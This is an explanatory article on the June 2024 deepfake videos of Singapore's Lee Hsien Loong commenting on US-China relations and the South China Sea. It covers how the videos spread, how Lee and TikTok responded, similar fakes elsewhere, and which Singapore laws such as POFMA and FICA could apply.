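# The June 2024 deepfake videos of Lee Hsien Loong on foreign affairs, and Singapore's deepfake laws

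## What did the videos show, and how did Lee and TikTok respond?

In June 2024 two deepfake videos on TikTok appeared to show Lee Hsien Loong, who had stepped down as Singapore's prime minister in May, commenting on US-China relations, tensions in the South China Sea and the two powers' dealings with the Philippines. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. On 27 June Lee used Facebook to warn the public about the videos and said they could harm Singapore's national interests. TikTok said the next day that it had removed them.

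Lee was prime minister until 14 May 2024, as the Free Press Journal noted in *Singapore SM Lee Hsien Loong Again Targeted By Deepfakes* (2024). His deputy, Lawrence Wong, succeeded him. When the videos appeared, Lee was still in the cabinet as Senior Minister and was much better known abroad than Wong.

The maker of such a video usually starts with genuine footage of a speech or an interview. Software trained on recordings of the speaker reads a new script in their voice, and a second program alters the mouth so that the lips match the new audio. Lee had described this method earlier in June, when scammers used it to impersonate him. He said they had mimicked his voice, laid the fake audio over real footage and matched his mouth movements to it.

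False videos about Lee's foreign policy circulated before the deepfakes did. In December 2021 the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined one in *【錯誤】網傳影片「關鍵時刻!李顯龍表態了新加坡宣布正式斷交台灣無條件支持中國武統!」* (2021). The video, which had drawn about 107,000 views, claimed that Lee had cut diplomatic ties with Taiwan (Singapore has never had any) and backed Chinese unification by force. A machine voice read the narration over photographs, so viewers had only an anonymous channel's word for what Lee had said, whereas with a cloned voice they seem to hear it from Lee himself. The older technique is still in use. Malay Mail (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 30 YouTube channels were running computer-voiced Mandarin videos about Singapore, some of which claimed that Lee was about to remove Wong.

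### The two videos

The fullest account of the June 2024 videos comes from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The news site TODAY carried CNA's report, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, archived it as *SM Lee warns of 'malicious' deepfake videos of him* (2024). One video used visuals from Lee's last media interview as prime minister and had over 190,000 plays after six days on TikTok. The other used a clip of Lee at a National Day Rally, the prime minister's major annual speech, and had more than 146,000 plays after two days, more than twice the interview video's daily rate.

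Counting back from 27 June gives posting dates of 21 June for the interview video and 25 June for the rally video. *Incident 988*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, uses the same dates. They could be a day off, since CNA's text also includes a reply TikTok gave on 28 June.

The same entry gives a combined figure of "over 190,000 views" for the two videos. That matches the count for the interview video alone, while CNA's figures for the two videos add up to more than 336,000. Both totals count plays rather than people. TikTok starts videos automatically as a user scrolls, and someone who watches a clip three times can add three plays. The figures also don't show how many viewers were in Singapore or how many believed what they heard.

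News outlets disagreed about the rally footage. Mothership, a Singapore news site, identified it as the 2019 rally and placed the interview at the Istana, the presidential palace, in April 2024. CNA wrote that the rally footage "looks like" the 2022 rally. On Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site in Taiwan, a volunteer examining a fake of Lee that was circulating there found that he had worn similar clothes in front of a similar orange backdrop in both years. However, the 2019 backdrop had three distinct blocks of colour, as did the one in the fake. Another reply on Cofacts had given the year as 2022. The backdrop evidence favours 2019, if the Taiwanese volunteer and the Singapore journalists were looking at the same video.

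Neither Lee nor the Singapore outlets published a transcript, quoted either video or named the foreign leaders the fake Lee passed judgement on, so the exact words of the June 2024 videos are not on the public record. Later writers have added their own details. In a case study that the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) summarised on its website, students described a fake of Lee making "inflammatory remarks about China" on an encrypted messaging platform in June 2025. They cited CNA's June 2024 report, which does not mention those remarks, that platform or that date.

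### Where the rally video probably came from

On 26 June, the day before Lee's warning, the Taiwan FactCheck Center published an analysis of a 73-second fake video of Lee that people were sharing on messaging apps and social media. In *【錯誤】網傳影片「新加坡前總理李顯龍說美國從來不是菲律賓、烏克蘭與台灣的朋友」*, the center's reporter 曾 (2024) traced the footage to Lee's rally speech of 18 August 2019. In the fake, Lee seems to argue that the United States will not win its contest with China and was never a friend of the Philippines, Ukraine or Taiwan, none of which he mentioned in the real speech.

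An engineer at Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security found that the maker had cloned Lee's voice and used a lip-sync tool on the picture, but that the mouth and the sound did not match in many places. The engineer suspected that the maker had blurred the image to hide this. The volunteer on Cofacts quoted a line from the Mandarin narration about thousands of Ukrainians dying and tens of millions losing their homes and becoming refugees. Lee could not have said that in 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

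曾 matched part of the script to remarks that Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector and US Marine intelligence officer, made on 12 June 2024 at a press conference of the Schiller Institute, a political think tank. Ritter was answering a journalist from the Philippines. In a rough Chinese transcript on Cofacts, apparently of that answer, he tells Filipinos that the United States is using them as a tool against China and will throw them away, and that China is their neighbour and friend. Ritter spoke about the Philippines and Ukraine but not Taiwan, which the fake's scriptwriter added. By using Lee's face and voice, the fake presented one American critic's opinion as the judgement of a statesman from the region.

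This was probably the rally video on TikTok. The two videos have the same subject and circulated in the same week, and they use the same footage if Mothership had the year right. But the Taiwanese analysis does not mention TikTok, and nobody has published a side-by-side comparison.

If it was the same video, part of its origin is known. The clip bore the name of an account, 縱橫AI大世界 (roughly, "roaming the great world of AI"), and 曾 found accounts of that name on two Chinese video platforms, Douyin and Xigua. An identical video had gone up on Xigua on 21 June, four days before the rally video reached TikTok. The account offered lessons in making AI videos and copying voices, and it had posted a series of altered speeches and interviews of Lee. In one, Lee appeared to call the Philippine president unintelligent. In others, he appeared to wish Chinese people a happy Mid-Autumn Festival and assess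 the characters of *Water Margin*, a classical Chinese novel.

That catalogue makes the motive harder to guess. The festival greetings could be padding from a covert propaganda outfit, or the work of a hobbyist who had a good model of Lee's voice and wanted an audience. The volunteer on Cofacts linked the clip to a wave of online messages that used the Philippines to stir distrust of the United States, and noted that China has long promoted such messages, but offered no evidence about who ran the account. No one has publicly named the person who ran it or the person who uploaded the videos to TikTok, who may have been someone else. The AI Incident Database lists the perpetrators as "unknown actors".

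### Lee's warning

In a short post on 27 June, Lee first distinguished the new videos from the scam videos he had warned about earlier that month. According to the text reproduced in the Free Press Journal, the new ones showed him giving opinions on foreign leaders, international affairs and "other subjects which I have spoken about". A fake is easier to believe when it covers a subject the real person often discusses. Lee wrote that the motive "may not be commercial", but the "malicious intent is clear". He gave no evidence about the maker, so he was inferring malice from what the videos contained. He may well be right, but if the rally video did come from the Xigua account, which also carried festival greetings and literary criticism, its maker could have been merely reckless.

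He contrasted the foreign-affairs videos with two investment scams. In December 2023, scammers altered an interview that Lee had given to the Chinese network CGTN so that he seemed to promote an investment platform supposedly devised by Elon Musk and backed by the Singapore government, and the presenter then urged viewers to click a link and register (*Singapore PM Lee issues warning after deepfake video of him*, South China Morning Post). On 2 June 2024 Lee warned of another video, which promised guaranteed returns. Nazren (2024), in *Lee Hsien Loong urges S'poreans not to believe deepfake video of him*, traced it to footage of Lee's 2023 National Day Message. Both scams targeted the savings of people who trusted Lee. Nobody reported a link or a product in the foreign-affairs videos. Whatever their maker gained, whether an audience or political influence, depended on people believing that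 Lee held these opinions, and those people could be anywhere. In *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Benjamin Ang and Muhammad Faizal warned that the videos could mislead foreigners who did not know Lee well.

Lee wrote that someone wanted the views to look like ones "supported by me or the Singapore government", which he called "dangerous and potentially harmful to our national interests". He treated attribution to himself and to the government as a single problem, and for a sitting cabinet member the two are nearly the same. He did not say which interests he meant, or which government might take offence.

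In the rest of the post, Lee advised people who came across such videos to check whether they were real, report them on the platform where they had found them, and look for authentic videos on the Prime Minister's Office website and YouTube channel or on official media sites. He told people not to share the videos, "not even to tell people that they are fake", because viewers might not read the comment and would wrongly assume that the video was real. Someone who saves a video and forwards it may also leave out the warning.

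Lee offered this as a judgement and cited no research. Following the advice may mean that people who have already seen the fake never hear from the friends best placed to correct them, but it rules out only sharing the video itself. Lee's own post showed still images from the two TikTok videos, which let readers recognise them without hearing the false speech.

### TikTok's removal

TikTok told CNA on Friday 28 June that it was aware of the videos and had "taken action" to remove them. In the statement CNA printed, TikTok did not say when it removed them or whether it acted because of its own detection systems, user reports, Lee's post or a government request. The order of events therefore does not prove that Lee's warning led to the removal, but it does show that TikTok had left the interview video up for most of a week.

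TikTok said it removed the videos under its own policy on misleading AI-generated content. It did not mention any order under Singapore law, such as the 2019 act on online falsehoods known as POFMA. The policy forbids content that falsely shows public figures in certain contexts, which a spokesperson said include being bullied, making an endorsement, or "taking a position on a political issue" or on "a matter of public importance".

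The June 2024 videos clearly fit that wording. As the spokesperson described the rule, TikTok needed only to conclude that the content was AI-made and misleading, and that it showed a public figure taking a political position he had not taken. It did not have to find that the maker meant harm, that a foreign state was involved or that anyone had believed the videos. The rule also covers false positions on a "commercial product", so an investment scam would have broken it too.

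However, the rule applied only on TikTok. The clip that 曾 examined was also on Xigua, and people in Taiwan were already forwarding copies through messaging apps, which TikTok's moderators could not reach.

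## Why are false words from Lee on foreign affairs sensitive?

A foreign viewer who believed the June 2024 videos would have been misled about Singapore's policy as well as Lee's opinions. Governments announce much of their foreign policy through their leaders' statements, and other governments watch these for changes and respond quickly. On 31 May 2024, the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., set out his country's legal case in the South China Sea at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. By 3 June, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Philippine President Marcos's Speech* (2024) that Marcos's remarks "disregard history and facts".

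Lee had been prime minister for almost twenty years (Sarmiento, *Wong to maintain 'neutral' stance*, 2024) and had spoken for Singapore throughout. Foreign leaders continued to deal with him after he stepped down. Marcos met him on the day of the Shangri-La speech, according to the Philippine presidential broadcaster, RTVM (2024). A viewer in Manila or Taipei who had watched Lee represent Singapore all that time had little reason to know how much he decided as Senior Minister.

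The change of prime minister added another risk. If a fake Lee contradicted Wong, outsiders might wonder whether the two men agreed and which of them to believe. In his last interview with local media as prime minister, broadcast on 10 May 2024, Lee said he expected other countries to probe the new team. The first video appeared about five weeks after the handover. Nobody has shown that the maker intended to create doubt about whether Lee and Wong agreed.

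### Singapore's position

Singapore tries to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with Local Media* (2024), a transcript from Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, Lee said Singapore and China have a free trade agreement and joint government projects in three cities. He said the United States invests heavily in Singapore and sends ships and aircraft there, and that more than a thousand Singaporean military personnel are in the United States at any time. Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China had been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013, while the United States was its leading source of foreign direct investment. An analyst it quoted said Singapore could not risk choosing between the two countries.

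China's claims in the South China Sea overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. Singapore has no claims there. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) said that the country "does not take sides on the merits of the rival claims", and the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used nearly the same words in a written reply to a parliamentary question (2026). He also took this position to Manila in April 2024, where he warned that military action in the sea would disrupt trade and set back the region's growth (Rocamora, *Singapore FM*, 2024).

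Singapore takes no side on who owns what in the South China Sea, but it does take a position on how the claimants should behave. It wants them to settle their disputes peacefully under international law, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and to respect every state's freedom to sail and fly through the area. Manila and Beijing watch this position closely because the Philippines bases its case on the convention and on a 2016 arbitration ruling that rejected most of China's claims. Singapore's ministers must therefore choose their words carefully to defend the law without endorsing a claimant.

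The government has also objected when foreigners tried to bring the dispute into Singapore. In May 2025 the US embassy posted a video that likened China to an inconsiderate neighbour in a Singapore housing block. CNA's *Singapore rejects attempts by foreign embassies to incite domestic reactions* quoted the foreign ministry's rebuke, issued a day later. The embassy posted its video openly, but a deepfake of Lee makes the foreign argument seem to come from a Singapore minister.

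### What Lee had really said

Lee often spoke about these subjects, which made the fakes plausible. One used visuals from his last interview as prime minister, apparently the one broadcast on 10 May. In the real interview, he called US-China relations "very tense" and predicted that the underlying conflict of interests would last more than ten years, perhaps more than twenty. He also said that outside influences reach Singaporeans through channels including TikTok, and that this had linked foreign policy with domestic politics.

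Lee had also discussed the Philippines. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum 2023* (2023), another transcript from the Prime Minister's Office, the moderator asked about Marcos's firmer line towards China. Lee acknowledged that the Filipinos had an alliance with the United States, but asked whether they really wanted "a fight where you will be the battleground". The remark annoyed people in the Philippines, where a large majority favoured a tougher stance. Richard Heydarian wrote in Asia Times that people were puzzled and critical, but he mentioned no protest from the government.

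The fake that the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined, probably the rally video, went much further. In it Lee seems to say that the United States was never a friend of the Philippines. In the real 2023 answer, he questioned whether a war would be in Filipinos' interest and called China the "most muscular" claimant. In the May 2024 interview, he said that America had a constructive role to play in the region. Someone who half remembered the "battleground" remark could still find the fake familiar, since both contain a warning to Filipinos about relying on American protection.

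Lee was also much more careful about judging other countries than the fake made him seem. When the Bloomberg moderator spoke of a "new mature China", Lee said it was not for Singapore to judge. When the moderator answered that a journalist was allowed to, Lee replied, "You are allowed to use words, but I have to use my own."

### The clash at Second Thomas Shoal

On 17 June 2024, four days before the first video appeared, Philippine sailors tried to resupply the BRP Sierra Madre, a navy ship that Manila keeps grounded on Second Thomas Shoal as an outpost. *Shifting Tactics at Second Thomas Shoal*, a study by AMTI, a Washington research project that tracks the disputed waters, reports that the Chinese coast guard, backed by militia and navy vessels, surrounded, rammed and boarded an inflatable boat and damaged it with knives and axes. The Philippine military said that one sailor lost a thumb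 and that the Chinese took phones and cases of guns. China blamed the Philippines for the collision and called its own coastguards "professional and restrained", according to a news report in the NUS Centre for International Law's *SCS News No.129* (2024).

A 1951 treaty commits the United States to help the Philippines if its public vessels come under armed attack. AMTI judged that no earlier incident had come so close to meeting that condition. On 21 June, Manila said it had not considered invoking the treaty. The interview video, in which a fake Lee talked about the two powers and the Philippines, went up on or about the same day, when Filipinos were already arguing about how far they could count on the United States.

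### The fake order from Marcos

Filipinos had heard a fake of their own president on the same dispute two months earlier. VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte's 'gentlemen's agreement' with China treason FAKE* (2024) reports that it was on TikTok from 20 April. Over images of the South China Sea, an AI-generated voice that sounded like Marcos's said, in a mix of English and Filipino, that he had ordered soldiers to retaliate against China if necessary. It also called an alleged secret "gentlemen's agreement" between his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, and China's president, Xi Jinping, a form of treason. Maitem's *'Audio deepfake' of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China* describes a YouTube version with a slideshow of Chinese vessels.

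The script closely followed the news. On 10 April the real Marcos had said he was "horrified" by the idea of such an agreement, and a senator had already suggested that it would amount to treason.

On 23 April, Marcos's communications office said that "no such directive exists nor has been made." Officials warned that the clip could affect the country's foreign policy, and the office said that police had identified a possible source. The original TikTok video got 149,900 likes before it came down. People kept sharing the clip after the denial, and VERA Files found on 10 May that it was still gaining attention. VERA Files reported no Chinese response to it.

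The fake order from Marcos was in one respect more dangerous than the videos of Lee. Marcos commands armed forces that face Chinese ships at close range, and a Chinese officer who believed the order was real might have acted within hours. Lee commands no forces in the South China Sea, so a false opinion from him would do damage more slowly, by making other countries trust Singapore less. But a false opinion is harder to deny than a false order. A government can say that no order exists, but if it says that a minister never made a remark, people can accept that the video is fake and still suspect that he privately agrees with it.

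### The 2019 dispute over a genuine post

Lee's real words had caused a diplomatic dispute five years earlier. On 31 May 2019 he posted condolences on Facebook for Prem Tinsulanonda, a former Thai prime minister, and recalled how South-East Asian states had joined in the 1980s to oppose "Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia". In January 1979 Vietnamese troops had driven out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed a large part of Cambodia's population, and they then stayed for a decade. Cambodia's ruling party has celebrated the overthrow as a liberation since 1980, as Thun (2021) explains in *"Invasion" or "Liberation"?*, which also covers the dispute over Lee's post.

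Cambodia's defence minister, Tea Banh, said Lee's account was untrue and asked his Singaporean counterpart to pass on a demand for a correction, according to Radio Free Asia's *Singapore PM Stirs Flap in Cambodia by Bringing up Vietnam's 1979 Invasion*. On 4 June, a spokeswoman for Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected to both the post and Lee's speech at the Shangri-La Dialogue, according to the ministry's *Remarks by MOFA Spokesperson Le Thi Thu Hang* (2019). She called parts of the speech "regrettable" and said Hanoi had raised the matter with Singapore's foreign ministry. Two days later, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, called Lee's statement an insult to the Vietnamese soldiers' sacrifice, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Singapore PM's Cambodia 'invasion' statement 'an insult' to Vietnam's sacrifice* (2019).

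The Cambodian foreign ministry went further, with its spokesperson saying the post showed that Singapore supported the Khmer Rouge and wanted them back, according to DTiNews' *Cambodian foreign ministry criticises Singaporean PM's remarks*. The ministry based this claim on one phrase in Lee's condolences.

On 7 June Balakrishnan telephoned both countries' foreign ministers. The same day, a spokesperson for Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Lee's references to the war reflected a longstanding view and that Singapore had had no sympathy for the Khmer Rouge (*Spokesperson Comments on PM Letter and 2019 SLD Speech*, 2019). Cambodia's foreign minister then said that the two countries remained "good neighbors" (The Cambodia Daily, *Cambodia, Singapore Agree to Be Good Neighbors After History Flap*).

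A few words from Lee about events forty years earlier occupied three foreign ministries for a week, which is good evidence that governments react to what he says. But he had published them on his own page, and nobody doubted that they were his. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that governments would react to an anonymous TikTok video, which a diplomat can check with a telephone call and Singapore can disown.

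### Do such fakes threaten national security?

In a July 2024 RSIS commentary, Benjamin Ang and Muhammad Faizal feared that foreigners misled by the videos would grow distrustful. They placed the videos in a wider pattern of states using false information to weaken an opponent's society before or during a conflict. Their main example was a fake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, which attackers posted on a Ukrainian news website they had broken into at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion. They also cited the Marcos audio, which they thought could have raised tensions enough to cause an unintentional conflict.

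Ang and Faizal also argued that because it is hard to tell who is behind an information operation, a third party can use one to set two states against each other. They therefore wanted the cyber defence agencies of South-East Asian countries to talk regularly, so that a government that finds a suspicious video could ask its neighbour about it before reacting.

Some later cases support parts of this argument. The Strategist's *China's high stakes and deepfakes in the Philippines* covered a different fake of Marcos, from July 2024. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found at least 80 inauthentic X accounts resharing it and judged that they were probably part of a covert Chinese state network. A state can therefore exploit a deepfake even if a private person made it. In December 2024, TikTok users told Filipinos that Singapore's former leaders backed independence for Mindanao,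 the southern Philippine island group. They used only a photograph of Lee with the Philippine vice-president, doctored to add flags. According to VERA Files' *Claim that ex-Singaporean leaders support 'Mindanao Republic' NOT TRUE* (2025), the posts drew 1.92 million views. That was several times as many as the June 2024 videos drew.

But the commentary is about what could happen. The June 2024 videos would damage Singapore's foreign relations only if foreigners believed them and enough of those people, or their governments, then treated Singapore differently. The play counts do not show whether foreigners believed the videos. The Zelensky fake is weak evidence that such videos change how people act, since Ang and Faizal say that others debunked and removed it, and do not say that any soldier obeyed it.

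No foreign government is known to have reacted publicly to the June 2024 videos. The nearest thing to a reaction was the technical help that an engineer at Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security gave fact-checkers. The AI Incident Database lists Singapore's relations with the United States and with China among the parties harmed, but its entry includes only one news report, from CNA, which describes no such damage. Two years later, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy still wrote only of the "potential" for diplomatic fallout.

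Silence in public does not rule out a private enquiry. In 2019 Vietnam took its complaint to Singapore's foreign ministry as well as to the press, and an embassy puzzled by a video in June 2024 could have contacted the ministry alone. Lee's warning may also have made it clear that the videos were fake before any embassy needed to ask. Lee and the RSIS writers had good reason to worry about harm to Singapore's foreign relations, but nobody has shown that it happened.

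The harm from some other fakes of Singapore's leaders is much easier to show. In 2026, a fake Lawrence Wong on a Zoom call helped scammers take US$3.8 million from one man (Beltran, *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, 2026). The Singapore Police Force released footage of a similar scam (*Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials*, 2026). The scammers had staged a meeting about the Strait of Hormuz that included fakes of Singapore's president and Canada's foreign minister. Ang and Faizal described similar calls in European politics, in which someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv spoke to the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna. A private call may be more likely than a public video to deceive an official, because the official has to respond at once and no fact-checker is watching.

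## Which laws could reach such a video outside an election?

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) was already available to Singapore's ministers in June 2024 and fitted the two videos well, but no minister is known to have used it against them. The other laws then in force fitted less well, because each required something that nobody has publicly shown about the videos, such as a foreign campaign or a crime listed in the law.

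### POFMA

Any minister can order action under POFMA if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister believes that an order is in the public interest. Both conditions appear in the Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019), and a Singapore Courts case brief cites the public-interest condition from the act as passed.

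The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) defines its terms broadly. A statement of fact is anything a reasonable person "would consider to be a representation of fact", and moving images and sounds count as statements. A statement is false if any part of it is misleading, even if only because of the context. Making it available to one internet user in Singapore counts as communicating it there.

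The act could cover the videos even though the fake Lee mostly gave opinions, such as on whether the United States was ever a friend of the Philippines. A realistic video of Lee giving an opinion also implies that he gave it, and this is a factual claim that can be false. In a written reply to Parliament on 6 May, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) confirmed that the act extends to deepfakes, saying that a minister can correct "online falsehoods communicated via deepfake videos".

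The maker's best defence would be that viewers could tell the video was synthetic. The clip that the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined, probably the rally video, showed an account name containing "AI". That name is a weak disclaimer on a video that uses Lee's face and voice.

The public-interest condition is even easier to meet. One of the public interests the act lists is "friendly relations of Singapore with other countries", which closely matches Lee's worry about the videos. A minister would have to show only that an order was "necessary or expedient" to protect those relations, not that Beijing, Washington or Manila had taken offence. The courts have little room to overrule the minister on the public interest, because under the bill the High Court can set aside an order to a poster only if that person did not communicate the statement, if the statement was true or was not a statement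 of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible.

A minister can issue an order to the person who posted the video or to the platform. A correction direction requires the poster to publish a notice that the statement is false, while a stop communication direction requires the poster to withdraw the video from users in Singapore. A platform may have to show a notice to everyone in Singapore who opens the video, or block the video there.

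The bill lets a minister use these powers even after a false statement "has ceased to be communicated". The minister can then order certain platforms to notify users in Singapore who they know saw it. If TikTok was one of those platforms, a minister could have made it contact the people who had watched the deepfakes of Lee before it took the videos down. Lee's Facebook post could reach those viewers only if they came across it or read about it in the news.

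POFMA also makes it a crime for anyone, inside or outside Singapore, to communicate a statement in the country while knowing or having reason to believe that it is false and likely to harm Singapore's friendly relations with other countries. An individual faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to S$50,000, and both limits double if the offender used a bot or an account with a false identity to speed up the spread. Whoever cloned Lee's voice knew that the words were not his, but prosecutors would have to find that person and prove the likely harm to foreign relations.

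The act's main weakness in this case is that correction notices and the blocks that platforms impose reach only users in Singapore. Benjamin Ang and Muhammad Faizal worried about foreigners who did not know Lee well. Those viewers would have kept seeing the videos without any notice unless the poster complied by deleting them. TikTok's removal under its own rules probably did more for them than a POFMA order to the platform would have.

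Neither Lee nor TikTok mentioned an order in June 2024, and a POFMA order would have been hard to keep quiet. A correction has to be public to work, and the authorities must announce a stop communication direction in the Gazette, the government's official journal. The lack of any report is therefore fairly good evidence that ministers left the matter to TikTok.

### FICA and the Guo Wengui accounts

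The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021, or FICA, deals with hostile information campaigns, in which foreigners or people working for them covertly try to influence Singapore's affairs. A minister can use it without identifying a false statement, but there must be a foreign link.

The government used these powers on 19 July 2024, three weeks after Lee's warning. It ordered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to block users in Singapore from seeing 95 accounts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Account Restriction Directions Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021* (2024). Between 17 April and 10 May, 92 of the accounts had published more than 120 posts with videos about the handover from Lee to Wong. The posts alleged that a foreign actor controlled Singapore and had secretly helped choose its new leader. Investigators linked these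 accounts to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman, and to organisations he had founded with Steve Bannon, the American political strategist. The other three accounts belonged to a Singapore chapter of one of those organisations.

The ministry based its order on the posts' coordination and timing, and on the network's record of spreading disinformation elsewhere. It concluded that the network could use the accounts for hostile campaigns against Singapore, so the order was partly a precaution. It did not allege that any government was behind Guo, which suggests that a private foreigner with an organised following can be enough to justify such an order.

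No public source ties Guo's network to the June 2024 videos. The posts described in the ministry's statement also concerned Singapore's leaders and appeared within a few months of the videos, but they ended six weeks before the first video went up, and the statement does not mention any deepfake of Lee. The politics also differ, since Guo's movement opposes the Chinese Communist Party, while the fake that was probably the rally video told viewers that the United States would lose to China.

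The available evidence suggests but does not prove that the June 2024 videos had a foreign maker. The probable rally video appeared on a Chinese platform before it reached TikTok, but anyone can copy a clip. A lone hobbyist would also be difficult to prosecute. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, FICA's offences concern people who secretly and knowingly work for a foreign principal to harm Singapore's public interest. They do not cover unintentional acts or Singaporeans who act for themselves.

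The Guo orders also came ten weeks after the last post. One case is weak evidence of how fast FICA can work, particularly if investigators needed the time to trace the accounts. But the June 2024 videos spread within days, and tracing their source first would have been a slow way to stop them.

The government does not appear to have restricted accounts under FICA since July 2024. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *FICA HIC Directions Issued*, last updated on 30 January 2026, lists only the orders of 19 July 2024. It omits technical assistance directions, which require platforms to give investigators information, so officials could have sent TikTok one over the deepfake of Lee without the public learning of it.

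### OCHA and the Broadcasting Act

The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (OCHA) lets the government order a platform to block content in Singapore on either of two grounds. According to MDDI's May 2026 reply, the first is a reasonable suspicion that online activity furthers an offence listed in the act's First Schedule. The second has a lower threshold: officials need only suspect, or have reason to believe, that the activity is preparation for a scam or for malicious cyber activity.

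The investment scams that used Lee's face clearly fall under the second ground. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), the police can act on a suspected scam whether or not it used AI, and they keep no count of deepfake reports because identifying AI-made content often takes forensic work. As far as anyone has reported, the June 2024 videos contained no request to viewers. Acting against them would therefore have required a listed offence, and the government has not named one that would cover a false opinion on foreign policy.

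Whether the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act depends heavily on the suspected offence, as a 2026 case shows. On 6 June they ordered YouTube, Facebook and X to block 14 posts claiming that Indians were overrunning Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) explains that the posts probably broke section 298A of the Penal Code, which forbids stirring up ill will between racial groups. The content had probably started on a platform based in China. A month later Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state, told Parliament that there was no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any particular government or organisation (Hamzah, 2026, *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space*). The police could act without such evidence because the posts themselves were the suspected crime.

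In the same sitting, Neo Kok Beng, a nominated MP, asked whether FICA and POFMA were too reactive. Goh answered that the government had various levers, including "going upstream", and regularly reviewed its laws. Another MP, David Hoe, asked whether OCHA could deal with AI-generated disinformation on non-English foreign platforms, and whether the government had sent orders to the platform where the posts originated. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, replied in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enforcement of online harms legislation's orders on non-English overseas platforms* (2026) that OCHA applies to content in any language, including AI-generated content, if it amounts to a listed offence. He said that "a number of platforms" had received orders and complied, but did not say whether they included the platform where the posts originated.

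The Broadcasting Act is the least likely of the four laws to apply. MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 2 March that the act allows the media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), to have social media services block "egregious" content, including content made with AI. Under the act, that term covers material such as child sexual abuse or incitement to terrorism. A deepfake of Lee talking about the South China Sea falls far outside that category.

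### The YouTube videos that drew no correction

POFMA thus fitted the June 2024 videos best, but a larger case in 2026, the Mandarin YouTube campaign against Wong, shows why ministers may leave it unused. The campaign began in late 2025. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos* reports that CNA spent three weeks analysing nearly 300 of the videos and found that seven in ten attacked him. The uploaders filled their posts with hashtags about Singapore and Wong so that the videos would crowd Chinese-language search results. The videos had millions of views, although experts told CNA that some of the views might have come from bots.

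Besides the videos claiming that Lee was plotting to remove Wong, others dealt with foreign affairs. Malay Mail reported that some portrayed Singapore as an American pawn, while others accused it of betraying the United States. Another set predicted that competition from a Chinese port would cause economic collapse, although Singapore's port had handled a record number of containers the previous year.

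An opposition MP, Fadli Fawzi, asked why the government had issued no correction over one of these videos, which called Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". MDDI (2026) replied on 5 March that Singaporeans would clearly see that the storylines were made up, that CNA and the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao had reported the government's statement on the videos, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts the ministry knew of. MDDI also acknowledged that similar ones had reappeared.

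The ministry could have issued a correction under POFMA but decided against it. Benjamin Ang wrote in RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026) that the content was "not explicitly illegal, and therefore not subject to regulation". That does not follow, because a minister can correct a false statement under POFMA even when the person who posted it committed no crime and believed it was true.

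How good the decision was depends mostly on the first reason. Another opposition MP, Sylvia Lim, asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding they are too obviously fake to need correcting, and how much public confusion would trigger action under OCHA. In its written reply in May, MDDI did not mention testing or give a threshold. It said officials weigh a range of factors in each case, conceded that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood online, and pointed to digital skills courses, including workshops on generative AI for older people. The ministry may have had good grounds for thinking nobody was fooled, but it has not published them.

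Ang's commentary gives a reason to doubt it. He argued that researchers and platforms watch English-language content much more closely than content in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, and that an official rebuttal in English may never reach someone who gets the news from exciting Mandarin videos. If it does, the people behind the videos can present it as an attempt by an English-speaking elite to suppress the truth. The statement in Lianhe Zaobao partly answers this, since it put the government's case in Chinese, but the paper's readers are not necessarily the people watching the videos. A POFMA notice on the video would reach those viewers, and the minister could specify its wording.

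Corrections might not achieve much against a campaign of this kind, though. Ang's commentary put the cost of a 20-minute AI-made video at one or two US dollars. Under the bill, a notice that a platform has to display can cover identical copies of a video, so a maker could avoid it by generating a new version with a different script. Officials would also be writing notices for videos that YouTube was about to delete anyway. The campaign's successors have produced many videos too. In July 2026, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) counted about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had more than three million views between them.

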